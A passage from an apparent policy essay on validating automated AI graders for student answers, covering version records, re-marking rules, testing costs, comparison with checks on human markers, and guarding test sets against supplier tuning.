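Coniam and colleagues provide part of such a record by stating that their results apply to version 2 of the scorer, retrained with data from September to December 2024. If someone finds a fault like the one in Massachusetts, these records show which other marks it could have affected.

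Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark every answer if nobody could explain a wrong mark. A workable rule is to re-mark all the affected answers if the cause is known. If it isn't, people can re-mark a random sample of 300 answers, then all the rest if the failures exceed the acceptance level.

### Objections about cost, human markers and tuning

Small suppliers may object to the cost of such tests. Running 300 concepts in five wordings, three times each, produces 4,500 replies. Hajizada and colleagues paid about 10 cents each time GPT-4.1 graded a student's assignment, and at that price the replies would cost around $450. People's time costs more, since checking 1,200 rephrasings at 30 seconds each takes ten hours, before anyone reads the failed replies. Williamson cites a warning by Casabianca and colleagues that the work needed to validate a ready-made model may cancel out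 much of the expected saving.

A group of schools can share the cost of testing by building one test set and using it for every supplier. A small supplier of practice help can use the 61-concept test. Cost is a weaker objection when marks have consequences, because students shouldn't bear the risk of a grader whose failure rate nobody can pay to measure.

Testing organisations do check human markers, which weakens another objection, that people face no such test. The e-Assessment Association points out that human markers get tired, drift and disagree. In McCaffrey and colleagues' case studies, one answer in every 20, or one in 10 for a less regular group of markers, already had an agreed mark, so that supervisors could measure each marker's accuracy. In one of the two studies, a second person also marked a random 5% of answers. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring*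 (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) quotes industry guidance that an AI scorer replacing people should meet the same standards of accuracy and reliability as human scoring of the same type of question.

The objection is right that these checks don't usually include reworded answers. The best response is to test human markers too, by adding rephrased versions to the answers with agreed marks. If human markers miss the 1% level, an exam body could reasonably accept an automated grader that does clearly better. It shouldn't rely only on that comparison, because an automated grader can easily match people on questions that people mark badly.

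The third objection is that suppliers will tune their systems to a fixed test. Repeated attempts help them even if they never see the questions. A grader with a true failure rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at that level, but up to a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The exam body should limit the number of attempts and report only the number and type of failures.

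It also needs to replace part of the test set. It could keep 200 items for comparing versions and write 100 new ones each year from students' recent questions and answers. If a system does much better on the old items, it may have been tuned to them, or the new items may be harder. Running an older, unchanged model on both sets can help distinguish between these explanations. Because the test questions pass through the supplier's servers, the contract should forbid the supplier to store them or train on them. Training on other rephrased questions is welcome, since a system that handles those better will probably also handle students' own wordings better.
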